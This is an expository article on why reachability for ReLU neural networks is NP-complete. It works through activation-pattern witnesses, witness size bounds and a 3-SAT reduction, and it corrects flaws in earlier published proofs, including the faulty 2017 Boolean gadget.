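# NP-hardness of reachability in ReLU networks, down to one hidden layer and the simplest weights

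## The reachability problem and what it takes to classify it

A neural network computes a function in many small steps, each of which adds up numbers with fixed weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The reachability problem asks whether a given network can turn some allowed input into an output of a specified kind. It is central to neural network verification, which tries to prove statements about a network's behaviour on every input in a region. For networks whose nonlinear function is the ReLU, max(0, x), the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that an algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three different values. The proofs need little more than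 arithmetic, but they depend on exact definitions, and the first published ones contained errors in the details.

### A small network, computed by hand

The networks in question consist of layers of nodes, also called neurons. The input layer holds the input numbers x₁, …, xₙ. Every node in a later layer takes the outputs y₁, …, yₖ of the layer before it and computes

σ(c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + cₖyₖ + b).

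The numbers c₁, …, cₖ are the node's weights, b is its bias, and σ is its activation function. A ReLU node uses σ(s) = max(0, s), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. An identity node outputs the sum unchanged. The hidden layers, which lie between the input and output layers, may contain both kinds of node, while the output layer has only identity nodes.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example with two inputs, three ReLU nodes in one hidden layer, one output and all biases equal to 0:

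- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, −x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

For the input (3, 5) the three sums are −2, 5 and −5. The ReLUs turn them into 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. For (4, −1) the sums are 5, −1 and 1, the ReLUs give 5, 0 and 1, and the output is 4. The network always computes the larger of its two inputs, because h₂ − h₃ equals x₂ and h₁ adds x₁ − x₂ whenever that is positive.

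A ReLU node is active when its sum is at least 0 and inactive otherwise. An activation pattern records which ReLU nodes are active and which are not. For example, only h₂ is active on the input (3, 5), while h₁ and h₃ are active on (4, −1). The network is a linear function as long as the pattern stays the same (where only h₂ is active, y = x₂), but k ReLU nodes allow up to 2ᵏ patterns.

Bollig then keeps the layout and changes the numbers:

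- h₁ = max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)
- y = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

Now (3, 2) gives 3.049 and (4, 93) gives 92.79, each close to the larger input but not equal to it. These weights make it much harder to see what the network does. If both inputs lie between 0 and 10, can the output reach 10.5, or even 11?

### Specifications and REACH

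*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) states such questions precisely using specifications, which are lists of linear inequalities that must all hold at once. Each inequality has the form c₁x₁ + … + cₖxₖ ≤ b with rational constants. Flipping the signs of the constants gives "≥", and two inequalities together give "=". An input specification constrains only the network's inputs, and an output specification constrains only its outputs. A specification is simple if each inequality bounds a single variable, so that it describes a box, possibly unbounded on some sides. For example, the conditions 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 10 are simple, but x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10 is not, because it involves two variables.

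The language has no "or", so a specification cannot restrict x to the values 0 and 1. Any linear inequalities that hold for both values also hold for every value in between.

Given a network N, an input specification φ_in and an output specification φ_out, the reachability problem (REACH) is to decide whether there is a real vector x such that x satisfies φ_in and N(x) satisfies φ_out.

In the example, φ_in is the box in which each input lies between 0 and 10. With the output specification y ≥ 10.5 the answer is yes, since the input (10, 0) gives 10.853. With y ≥ 11 the answer is no, and proving it requires an argument that covers every input in the box. Here the three weights into the output node are positive, so y is a convex function of the inputs, and a convex function on a box takes its largest value at a corner. The four corners give 0.07, 10.042, 9.994 and 10.853, all below 11. If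 the output weights had mixed signs, y might not be convex, and this argument would not apply.

### Safety as a "no" answer

Verification usually starts from a statement about all inputs, whereas REACH is about whether a suitable input exists. To express verification as a REACH problem, we describe the forbidden outputs and ask whether the network can reach them.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, did this for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU nodes each. The inputs describe the encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds. The outputs are scores for five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One of the properties concerns an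 intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone: the score for "clear of conflict" should then stay below 1500. As an instance of REACH:

- the input specification is distance ≥ 55947.691 feet, own speed ≥ 1145 feet per second, intruder's speed ≤ 60 feet per second;
- the output specification, which describes the forbidden outcome, is score for "clear of conflict" ≥ 1500.

A yes answer means that some encounter in this region breaks the property. Otherwise, the network satisfies it for all of the infinitely many encounters the input specification covers.

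Specifications can be more complex than the two here. Another ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This property fails if that score is at most each of the other four, which takes four inequalities with two variables each to express. Other properties require a certain advisory to have the lowest score. They fail if any of the other four advisories has a lower score. Since specifications cannot express "or", the verifier has to solve four REACH instances, one for each of those advisories. Similarly, robustness, the requirement that small changes to an image not change its label, takes one instance for each wrong label.

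### The vocabulary of complexity theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the instance, the number of bits needed to write it down. A rational number takes about as many bits as its numerator and denominator have binary digits. The distance threshold above, 55947691/1000, has size 39 by Bollig's formula. The size of a REACH instance is the total size of its weights, biases and constants. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an instance of size s never exceeds some fixed power of s, such as s³. Doubling the size multiplies that bound by eight, whereas a bound of 2ˢ doubles with every added bit.

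Linear programming is a problem about real numbers that is easy in this sense. A linear program is a system of linear inequalities, possibly with a linear quantity to maximise. For example, the system x + y ≤ 4, x ≥ 1, y ≥ 2 has the solution (1, 2), but it has no solution if the 4 is replaced by 2. Known algorithms decide in polynomial time whether such a system has a solution. As Bollig points out, reachability for a network with only identity nodes is a linear program, since every node contributes one linear equation and the specifications contribute their inequalities. The hardness of REACH must therefore come from the ReLU nodes.

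The hard problem that serves for comparison is 3-SAT. An instance is a formula over n Boolean variables, which can be true or false, with m clauses. A clause joins three literals by "or", a literal being a variable or its negation, and the formula joins the clauses by "and". An example with n = 4 and m = 3 is

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄).

The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes the whole formula true. In this example, setting X₂ and X₄ to true does so, whatever the values of the other two variables. Trying all assignments of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts, which is 16 here and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred variables.

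A satisfying assignment is easy to check by looking for a true literal in each clause, even though finding one may be laborious. The assignment is a witness, a piece of data of polynomial size with which anyone can check a yes answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes instance has a witness and no other instance does, so 3-SAT is in NP. For REACH, the obvious candidate for a witness is the input x itself. Using x requires an argument that it need not have too many digits, which the first published proof left out.

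A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of the instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves yes and no answers. For example, 3-SAT reduces to the problem of solving linear inequalities in variables that may only be 0 or 1. The clause ¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃ becomes

(1 − x₁) + x₂ + (1 − x₃) ≥ 1,

which fails exactly when all three literals are false. The restriction to 0 and 1 matters. If the variables could take any value in between, one could set them all to ½, every left-hand side would come to 3/2, and even an unsatisfiable formula would turn into a solvable system. Inputs to a neural network are real numbers, so anyone who wants to reduce 3-SAT to REACH runs into this difficulty.

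A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and reductions can be chained, so reducing 3-SAT to another problem proves that problem NP-hard too. The 0-or-1 inequalities are therefore NP-hard. They are also in NP, with the solution as the witness, and a problem that is both NP-hard and in NP is called NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and an algorithm for one would yield algorithms for all. Whether such an algorithm can exist is the open P versus NP question. NP-hardness describes a problem as a whole, so individual instances can still be easy, as the two questions about the three-node network were.

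A network is safe if it avoids the forbidden outputs on all allowed inputs, so the answer to the safety question is *yes* exactly when the answer to REACH is *no*. This puts safety in coNP, the class of problems whose *no* answers have witnesses. Checking that a formula is false under every assignment is also in coNP, since a single satisfying assignment refutes it. Because REACH is NP-complete, safety is coNP-complete. Bollig proves the corresponding theorem for a wider class of statements about ReLU networks. Membership in coNP means that every unsafe network has a short proof that it is unsafe, but it is unknown whether every safe network has a short proof that it is safe. If every safe network did, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

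### Conventions

Four conventions matter for what follows, and papers differ on some of them.

Weights, biases and the constants in specifications are rational numbers, because an instance must have a finite size and an arbitrary real number can have infinitely many digits that follow no rule. The inputs x range over all real numbers. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021), the earlier conference paper, allowed real weights, and the journal version restricted them to rationals.

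The theorems assume exact arithmetic. A computer that runs a network rounds its intermediate results, so an output that is reachable in exact arithmetic may be unreachable on the machine, or vice versa.

Specifications can use only non-strict inequalities, so "≤" is allowed and "<" is not. This matters for the ACAS Xu property, which Katz and colleagues describe in words as a score below the threshold but formalize as a score of at most 1500. A violation of the formal version is a score strictly greater than 1500, which a specification cannot express. Asking whether a score "≥ 1500" is reachable is more cautious, because a no answer establishes both versions. The problem would stay in NP even with strict inequalities, since the membership proof of Sälzer and Lange can accommodate them.

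Depth is the number of hidden layers, so the network that computes the maximum has depth one. Bollig counts the hidden and output layers, which makes two, and many papers likewise call such a network a 2-layer network. The formal definition of Sälzer and Lange also includes the input layer, which makes three, but they too write "just one layer" when they mean one hidden layer. The ACAS Xu networks have eight layers by Katz and colleagues' count, six of them hidden.

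### The proofs from 2017 to 2022

Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness claim in 2017, in an appendix to the paper on their verification algorithm Reluplex. Their proof has two parts, membership in NP and a reduction from 3-SAT, and each contains a mistake. The membership part uses the input as a witness without bounding its size. In the reduction, a small piece of network meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 fails to do so.

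A year later Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, gave an NP-completeness proof for a problem they also call reachability but define differently. Their problem is to find the smallest and largest values that a function of the outputs takes over a region of inputs, up to an error tolerance. They too reduce from 3-SAT, but Sälzer and Lange reject the way their proof turns real numbers into truth values.

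An extended version of the 2017 paper, *Reluplex* (2022), appeared online in 2021 and in print the following year. It repairs the reduction but repeats the membership argument unchanged. In October 2021 Sälzer and Lange presented their conference paper. They saw "no reason to doubt" the claim itself, repaired both halves of the proof, and showed that REACH is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their 2022 journal version adds the missing bound on the size of the input, extends membership in NP to all piecewise linear activation functions, and proves hardness for networks without identity nodes in their hidden layers.

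## Showing that the problem lies in NP

The 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues uses the input itself as the witness. To check it, one runs the network on it and tests whether the input and output satisfy their specifications.

The checking part is sound for ReLU networks. A node multiplies the values it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and, if it is a ReLU node, replaces a negative sum with 0. It never multiplies two computed values together, so each layer adds only about as many bits to the numbers as its weights and biases contain. If the input has s bits and each of L layers has w bits of weights and biases, the final numbers have on the order of s + Lw bits, and a computer can compute them in polynomial time.

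The proof has a gap because it does not bound s. It therefore does not rule out an instance of a thousand bits whose only suitable inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ digits, or infinitely many. Sälzer and Lange point out that without any bound, the argument does not even show that a computer could find every yes answer by trying candidates one after another, since no list contains all real numbers.

The extended version of 2021 left this gap open. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) finds the same gap in an earlier proof about ε-equivalence, the property that two networks' outputs never differ by more than ε.

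### The same argument with squares

We can test whether the missing bound is a formality by keeping the argument and changing the activation function. Suppose a node may compute σ(s) = s², and take a network with one input x, one hidden node h = x² and the output y = h. The output specification is y = 2.

This is a yes instance because x = √2 and x = −√2 both work. They are the only inputs that do, and both are irrational, so no witness of the proposed kind exists. Yet the 2017 argument applies word for word to this network, so a complete proof must use some property of ReLU that squaring lacks.

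Even rational inputs can be too long to write down in polynomial time. Suppose a network has two inputs and L hidden layers. In each layer, one node squares its input, starting from x₁, and an identity node passes x₂ on unchanged. The output is y = x₁^(2^L) − x₂. If the specifications require x₁ = 2 and y = 0, then x₂ must be 2^(2^L), which has 2^L + 1 binary digits. With L = 50, the network has about a hundred nodes, but x₂ has more than 10¹⁵ digits. Running the network on such an input would also take exponential time, so the solution can't be checked in polynomial time either.

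A different choice of witness is unlikely to put reachability for networks with squaring nodes in NP. Squaring nodes can compute products, since uv = ((u + v)² − u² − v²)/2, so a network of them can express systems of polynomial equations. Deciding whether such a system has a real solution is the standard hard problem for the class ∃ℝ, which contains NP and may well be larger. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists reachability as ∃ℝ-hard for many common non-linear activation functions.

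### Guessing the activation pattern

In their 2021 paper, Sälzer and Lange avoid the problem by using an activation pattern as the witness instead of an input. The pattern takes one bit for each ReLU node, so it is always shorter than the instance. Given a pattern, the check runs as follows.

1. Introduce a variable for each input and for the output of each node. Write s for the weighted sum of a node, bias included, and h for its output.
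2. For each identity node, add the equation h = s.
3. For each ReLU node that the pattern marks as active, add s ≥ 0 and h = s.
4. For each ReLU node that the pattern marks as inactive, add s ≤ 0 and h = 0.
5. Add the inequalities of both specifications.
6. Solve the resulting linear program, and accept the pattern if it has a solution.

Every condition on the list is linear, because the pattern fixes whether each ReLU outputs zero or its input. Together the conditions form a linear program about as long as the instance, so the check takes polynomial time.

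It also gives the right answer. If some input x meets both specifications, run the network on x and record which nodes are active. The values at the nodes then solve the linear program for this pattern. Conversely, any solution of the program for any pattern assigns to each node exactly the value that the network would compute, so its input part answers the reachability question. (Strictly speaking a node with sum 0 is active, while step 4 also lets it count as inactive. This does no harm, since both formulas give 0.)

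The witness specifies the activation pattern but not the input. Once the pattern is known, linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time, so the hard part of REACH is choosing the pattern.

A small network shows the procedure at work. It has one input, two ReLU nodes and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, ½ − x)
- h₂ = max(0, x − ½)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The input specification is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the output specification is y = ½. For the pattern "h₁ active, h₂ inactive" the linear program consists of

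- ½ − x ≥ 0 and h₁ = ½ − x, for the first node;
- x − ½ ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0, for the second;
- y = h₁ + h₂, for the output node;
- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y = ½, from the specifications.

The equations give y = ½ − x = ½, so x = 0, and this value satisfies all the inequalities. The other three patterns lead to equally small programs:

| h₁ | h₂ | values of x that fit the pattern | y for these x | solution with y = ½ |
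|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x = ½ | 0 | none |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ ½ | ½ − x | x = 0 |
| inactive | active | ½ ≤ x ≤ 1 | x − ½ | x = 1 |
| inactive | inactive | x = ½ | 0 | none |

Two of the four patterns are witnesses. The solutions are exactly 0 and 1, so this formula will be useful in the hardness proof, where real inputs must represent truth values.

If one pattern's program has no solution, the answer may still be yes, because another pattern's program may have one. With the output specification y = ¾, the second row would require x = −¼ and the third x = 5/4, both outside the allowed range, and the other two rows still give y = 0. All four patterns fail, so the answer is no.

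### A short input exists after all

The pattern proof places REACH in NP without bounding the size of inputs. In 2021 Sälzer and Lange wrote that they knew of no argument for such a bound. In their 2022 journal version, they derive one from the same proof, using the standard fact that if a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose size is polynomial in the size of the program.

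To see why, suppose a system of linear inequalities has a solution. We can multiply each inequality by its denominators to make all coefficients integers, and write each variable as a difference of two nonnegative variables. The solutions then form a region with flat sides that contains no complete straight line, and every such region has a corner. If there are now r variables, r independent inequalities hold with equality at the corner, so the corner is the only solution of r linear equations in r unknowns.

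Cramer's rule writes each coordinate of such a solution as a quotient of two determinants, whose entries are integers from the system. If the entries have absolute value at most 2ᴮ, the determinant is a sum of r! products, each at most 2^(rB) in absolute value. It therefore has at most about

rB + log₂(r!)

binary digits, and log₂(r!) is at most r log₂ r. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (2026) uses this estimate for a related problem about building networks from given weights. Hadamard's inequality, another bound on determinants, improves it slightly, to about rB + (r/2) log₂ r. *An Effective Positivstellensatz over the Rational Numbers for Finite Semialgebraic Sets* (2024), a work on polynomial inequalities, states the bound in that form. With 100 variables and B = 10, the first estimate gives about 1,525 digits and the second about 1,332. The number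 itself can be astronomically large, but anyone can write it down.

For every yes instance of REACH, the linear program of some pattern has a solution. That program has rational coefficients and is about as long as the instance, so it also has a short solution, and the input part of that solution is a short x that meets both specifications. Guessing an input, running the network and checking the output is therefore a correct procedure, provided that the proof includes this bound on the length of x.

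Some networks need very small or very large inputs. For example, a network may have one input x ≥ 0 and L hidden layers with one node each. Each node computes h = max(0, 2h′) from the previous value h′, so the output is 2^L·x. If the output specification is y = 1, only x = 2^(−L) satisfies it. For L = 100 this is about 8 · 10⁻³¹, but as a fraction it has numerator 1 and a denominator with 101 binary digits. By the formula in Bollig's notes, its size is L + 5, or 105. Each layer adds at least a few bits to the instance and only one bit to the witness, whereas each layer of the squaring network doubled the length of the number.

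The comparison depends on the instance listing every layer. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove a similar bound for a network that receives its own output as its next input, up to T times. They don't need variables for the hidden nodes because, for a fixed pattern, every sum in the network is a linear function of x plus a constant, with coefficients of polynomial length. Their bound on the length of the witness is polynomial in T and in the size of the network and the specifications. That is enough for NP if the instance gives T in unary, as a string of T marks. If T is in binary, 40 bits are enough to specify a trillion steps, and the bound becomes exponential in the size of the instance. This version of the problem is complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP with exponentially long witnesses. NEXP is known to be strictly larger than NP.

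### Activations with more than two pieces

The 2022 proof by Sälzer and Lange covers any piecewise linear activation function, not only ReLU. Such a function consists of finitely many linear pieces separated by breakpoints t₁ < t₂ < …, and it equals aᵢs + bᵢ for tᵢ ≤ s < tᵢ₊₁. Examples are the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of turning them into 0, and the clipping function, which is 0 below 0, s between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1.

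The witness now specifies a piece for each node, which takes a few bits per node instead of one. The linear program contains the inequalities that restrict s to that piece and the equation h = aᵢs + bᵢ.

The definition also permits functions with jumps, such as the step function that gives 0 for s < 0 and 1 for s ≥ 0, and these need more care than ReLU. If the linear program for the lower piece used the constraint s ≤ 0, it would accept the output 0 at s = 0, where the true output is 1. The check therefore has to enforce s < 0, but linear programs do not have strict inequalities. This problem does not occur for functions without jumps, because neighbouring pieces agree at the breakpoint.

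The usual remedy is to replace every strict inequality s < t by s + u ≤ t, with the same new variable u each time, add the constraint 0 ≤ u ≤ 1, and maximise u. If the original system has a solution, the smallest gap t − s in it is positive, and u can take that value (or 1, if the gap is larger). Conversely, any solution with u > 0 satisfies all the strict inequalities. The original system is therefore solvable exactly when the maximum of u is positive. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) uses this test in its proof that a problem about removing watermarks from graph neural networks lies in NP.

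Sälzer and Lange's proof handles strict inequalities a little differently, and not quite correctly. It writes each one as s ≤ t + z, with a separate variable z for each, minimises the vector (z₁, z₂, …) and checks whether all its entries are negative. But a linear program minimises a single number, and it is unclear what the smallest vector would be.

Minimising the sum of the entries does not work either. Suppose two step nodes have the sums x − 1 and −x, and the witness puts both in the lower piece, so that x must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The program then contains x − 1 ≤ z₁ and −x ≤ z₂, and every x attains the minimum of z₁ + z₂, which is −1. A solver may therefore return x = 0 with z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0, which fails the check, although x = ½ would have passed. With one common variable u, the inequalities are x − 1 + u ≤ 0 and −x + u ≤ 0, and the maximum u = ½ is attained only at x =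 ½. The theorem is correct, and its proof needs only this change.

The same variable u handles strict inequalities in specifications, which some verification questions need. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, for example, the question is whether two classifiers always choose the same class. A counterexample is an input on which some other class scores strictly higher in the second network. The paper also proves membership by guessing which piece each ReLU uses and solving a linear program.

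### Why the constants must be rational

The bound on the size of solutions holds for linear programs with rational coefficients. It can fail for real weights, which the 2021 paper still allowed. For example, a network that computes y = √2·x reaches y = 1 only at x = 1/√2, which is irrational.

The journal version has rational weights but still lets the breakpoints of activation functions be real numbers, which reopens the gap for functions with jumps. Let f(s) be 1 for s ≥ √2 and 0 otherwise, and let g(s) be 1 for s ≥ −√2 and 0 otherwise. All the linear pieces are constants, 0 or 1. A network with two hidden nodes can compute

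y = f(x) + g(−x).

The first term is 1 exactly when x ≥ √2, and the second is 1 exactly when x ≤ √2. Under the output specification y = 2, the only suitable input is therefore x = √2, as in the squaring network. This instance is a counterexample to the claim that every yes instance has a short input.

Requiring rational breakpoints removes the counterexample, and the activation functions in common use already satisfy this requirement. If a function has no jumps, two neighbouring pieces aᵢs + bᵢ and aᵢ₊₁s + bᵢ₊₁ meet at the breakpoint, so s = (bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ)/(aᵢ − aᵢ₊₁) there, which is rational whenever the coefficients are. The counterexample therefore never affected the results for ReLU.

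### The mixed-integer encoding

Sälzer and Lange also describe a translation of REACH into mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Deciding whether such a program has a solution is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time translation of every REACH instance would give a second proof of membership in NP. Sälzer and Lange explain why this translation does not cover every instance.

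For a ReLU node with weighted sum s and output h, it uses an extra variable r, a whole-number variable δ, and two positive constants M⁺ and M⁻:

- h − r = s, with h ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0
- h ≤ M⁺(1 − δ)
- r ≤ M⁻δ

Since h and r cannot be negative, the integer δ must be 0 or 1. If δ = 0, the last line forces r = 0, so h = s and the node is active. If δ = 1, the second line forces h = 0, so r = −s and the node is inactive. The values of δ for all nodes are again the activation pattern, which is now part of the program instead of a separate witness.

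The constants must be large enough that −M⁻ ≤ s ≤ M⁺ holds for all relevant inputs. In the network with h₁ = max(0, ½ − x) and h₂ = max(0, x − ½), both sums stay between −½ and ½ when 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, so ½ is large enough for all the constants. Setting them to ¼ would restrict x to values between ¼ and ¾, which excludes both solutions of y = ½, so the answer would wrongly be no.

When the input specification restricts every input to a bounded interval, suitable constants are easy to compute layer by layer from the intervals and the weights. But a specification may leave an input unbounded, for example by requiring only x ≥ 0. The sums can then be arbitrarily large, and no constant works for all inputs.

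The bound on the size of inputs makes the encoding work for every instance. If every yes instance has a suitable input with at most p bits, one can add the condition −2ᵖ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 2ᵖ for every input without changing the answer, and compute the constants from these intervals. The constants are huge, but can be written with polynomially many bits. The encoding cannot replace the pattern argument, because that argument supplies the value of p. This matters little in practice, since verification problems usually come with bounded inputs, such as pixel values or speeds.

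### Specifications with "or"

The problem stays in NP even if specifications may contain "or". The witness can then also include, for each disjunction, an alternative that holds, and only these alternatives go into the linear program. For the ACAS Xu properties that otherwise take four REACH instances, a single witness would contain the activation pattern and the advisory that wrongly beats the required one.

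Bollig proves a general theorem of this kind for formulas that combine linear inequalities, strict or not, with "and" and "or". The formulas may refer to several ReLU networks at once and may state that a network does *not* produce a certain output. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-complete, so it is no harder than REACH, up to polynomial factors. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, studies a range of robustness and minimisation questions and finds that most of them are in P or NP when the activations are piecewise linear.

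The method stops working when a question combines "there is" with "for all", such as whether there is one trigger, a fixed change to the input, that has a certain effect on every input. A witness would have to contain the trigger and also show that it works on infinitely many inputs, each with its own activation pattern. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists a version of this problem, with triggers from a finite grid of values, as complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

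### Networks with few ReLU nodes

The pattern proof also gives an algorithm, which goes through all 2ᵏ activation patterns of a network with k ReLU nodes and solves one linear program for each. If k is at most 10, for example, it solves at most 1,024 linear programs, regardless of the number of inputs, identity nodes and layers or the length of the weights. Sälzer and Lange conclude that REACH is solvable in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU nodes, or of nodes with other piecewise linear activations. The number of linear programs stays polynomial even if k grows logarithmically with the instance size s, because if k is at most c·log₂ s for a constant c, then 2ᵏ is at most sᶜ.

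In this plain form, the method is impractical for larger networks. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes, so it would take up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 · 10⁹⁰) linear programs. Practical solvers also search over patterns, but they try to rule out most of them without checking each one.

Combined with the algorithm, a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT that always produced networks with at most 10 ReLU nodes, or any other fixed number, would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, the number of ReLU nodes therefore has to grow with the size of the formula.

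## Showing that the problem is NP-hard by encoding 3-SAT

Membership in NP limits how hard REACH can be. Showing that it is also NP-hard requires a reduction from 3-SAT, which here means turning any formula into a network and two specifications. Katz and colleagues build such a network from gadgets, small pieces of network that each do one job. Three of them correctly compute "not", "or" and "and" for inputs that are 0 or 1. A fourth is meant to keep the inputs at or near these two values but fails to do so.

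### A network that counts true clauses

Suppose for now that every input is 0 or 1, where 1 stands for true. The three working gadgets are:

- **not:** the literal ¬X has the value 1 − x, which an identity node can compute.
- **or:** a clause whose literals have the values p, q and r gets the output c = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r).
- **and:** the output node adds up the clause outputs, y = c₁ + … + cₘ.

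If all three literals of a clause are false, the ReLU node receives 1 and the clause output is 0. If at least one literal is true, the ReLU node receives 0 or less and the clause output is 1. The sum y is therefore the number of true clauses, and the output specification is y = m.

For the formula from the first section,

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄),

the network computes

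- c₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
- c₂ = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − x₁) − x₂ − (1 − x₃))
- c₃ = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − x₂) − x₃ − x₄)
- y = c₁ + c₂ + c₃

and the output specification is y = 3. Four of the sixteen possible inputs give these values:

| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | true literals in each clause | c₁, c₂, c₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
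| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |

Ten of the sixteen inputs give 3, and they are exactly the satisfying assignments. The other six give 2, because no assignment makes two of these clauses false at once.

The second row shows why the clause gadget needs a ReLU node. If the network only added up the true literals, this input would score 4, more than the required 3, although the second clause is false. The ReLU node prevents this by capping each clause at 1, so c is always the smaller of 1 and p + q + r, even when the literals have values other than 0 and 1.

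The network has three hidden layers. The first contains the literals, the second has one ReLU node for each clause, and the third has an identity node for each clause output. Nodes can only read from the layer before them, so the first layer includes identity nodes that pass on the inputs that occur without a negation. A formula with m clauses has at most 3m literals, so the network has at most 5m + 1 nodes besides its inputs. All the weights and biases are −1, 0 or 1. A program can construct this network in polynomial time, so if inputs could only be 0 or 1, the proof would be complete.

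### Inputs between 0 and 1

However, inputs are real numbers, and as the first section noted, a specification that accepts 0 and 1 also accepts the values between them. Similarly, if a specification accepts vectors u and v, it accepts their midpoint, because each weighted sum there is the average of its values at u and v. So a specification that accepts (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1) also accepts (½, …, ½).

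Sälzer and Lange, like Bollig, give the slightly different reason that the 0/1 vectors do not form a box. This is enough for simple specifications, which can only describe boxes. The midpoint argument covers every specification, including one that uses a condition such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 to describe a triangle.

If the vector (½, …, ½) is allowed as an input, the network computes y = m for every formula, even an unsatisfiable one. Each clause adds up to 3/2, as in the 0-or-1 inequalities of the first section, so its output is 1. The same happens whenever all inputs lie between ⅓ and ⅔, because each literal is then at least ⅓ and each clause adds up to at least 1.

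The output specification is as limited as the input specification, but it applies to values computed by the network, which is not linear. If the network computes a suitable function of x, a linear inequality on the result can separate 0 and 1 from the values between them. A part of the network that computes such a function is called a Boolean gadget.

### The Boolean gadget of 2017

Katz and colleagues choose a small number ε > 0 and add two ReLU nodes for each input, which compute

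g(x) = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε).

They require 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 in the input specification and 0 ≤ g(x) ≤ ε in the output specification. They write that it is "straightforward to show" that x meets these conditions exactly when it lies in [0, ε] or [1 − ε, 1]. An input that stands for "true" may now be slightly less than 1, so they also relax the condition on y to m(1 − ε) ≤ y ≤ m.

The claim about g is wrong. Take ε = 0.1:

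- from x = 0 to x = 0.1, only the first term counts, and g falls from 0.1 to 0;
- from x = 0.1 to x = 0.9, both terms are 0;
- from x = 0.9 to x = 1, only the second term counts, and g rises from 0 to 0.1.

For every x between 0 and 1, g(x) is between 0 and 0.1, so x passes. Sälzer and Lange give x = 2ε as a counterexample and remark that all inputs between 0 and 1 pass for any ε up to ½. Inputs below 0 or above 1 fail because g(x) is greater than ε. The condition g(x) ≤ ε therefore only repeats the input specification.

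A different upper limit would not have helped, because g is convex, like every sum of ReLU nodes with positive weights. If a convex function is at most b at 0 and at 1, it is at most b everywhere in between. Excluding the values in between requires a *lower* limit on g that is greater than 0, and both published repairs impose one.

### Every formula becomes a yes instance

With the faulty gadget, the vector (½, …, ½) meets all the conditions. Each gadget outputs 0 and the clause network outputs y = m, both of which are permitted. The reduction therefore turns every formula, satisfiable or not, into a yes instance of REACH.

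The smallest clear illustration is the formula with all eight clauses on three variables:

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃).

Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, the one whose three literals are all false under that assignment. For example, if X₁ and X₃ are true and X₂ is false, the sixth clause is false. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and the clause network outputs 7 for each of the eight 0/1 inputs.

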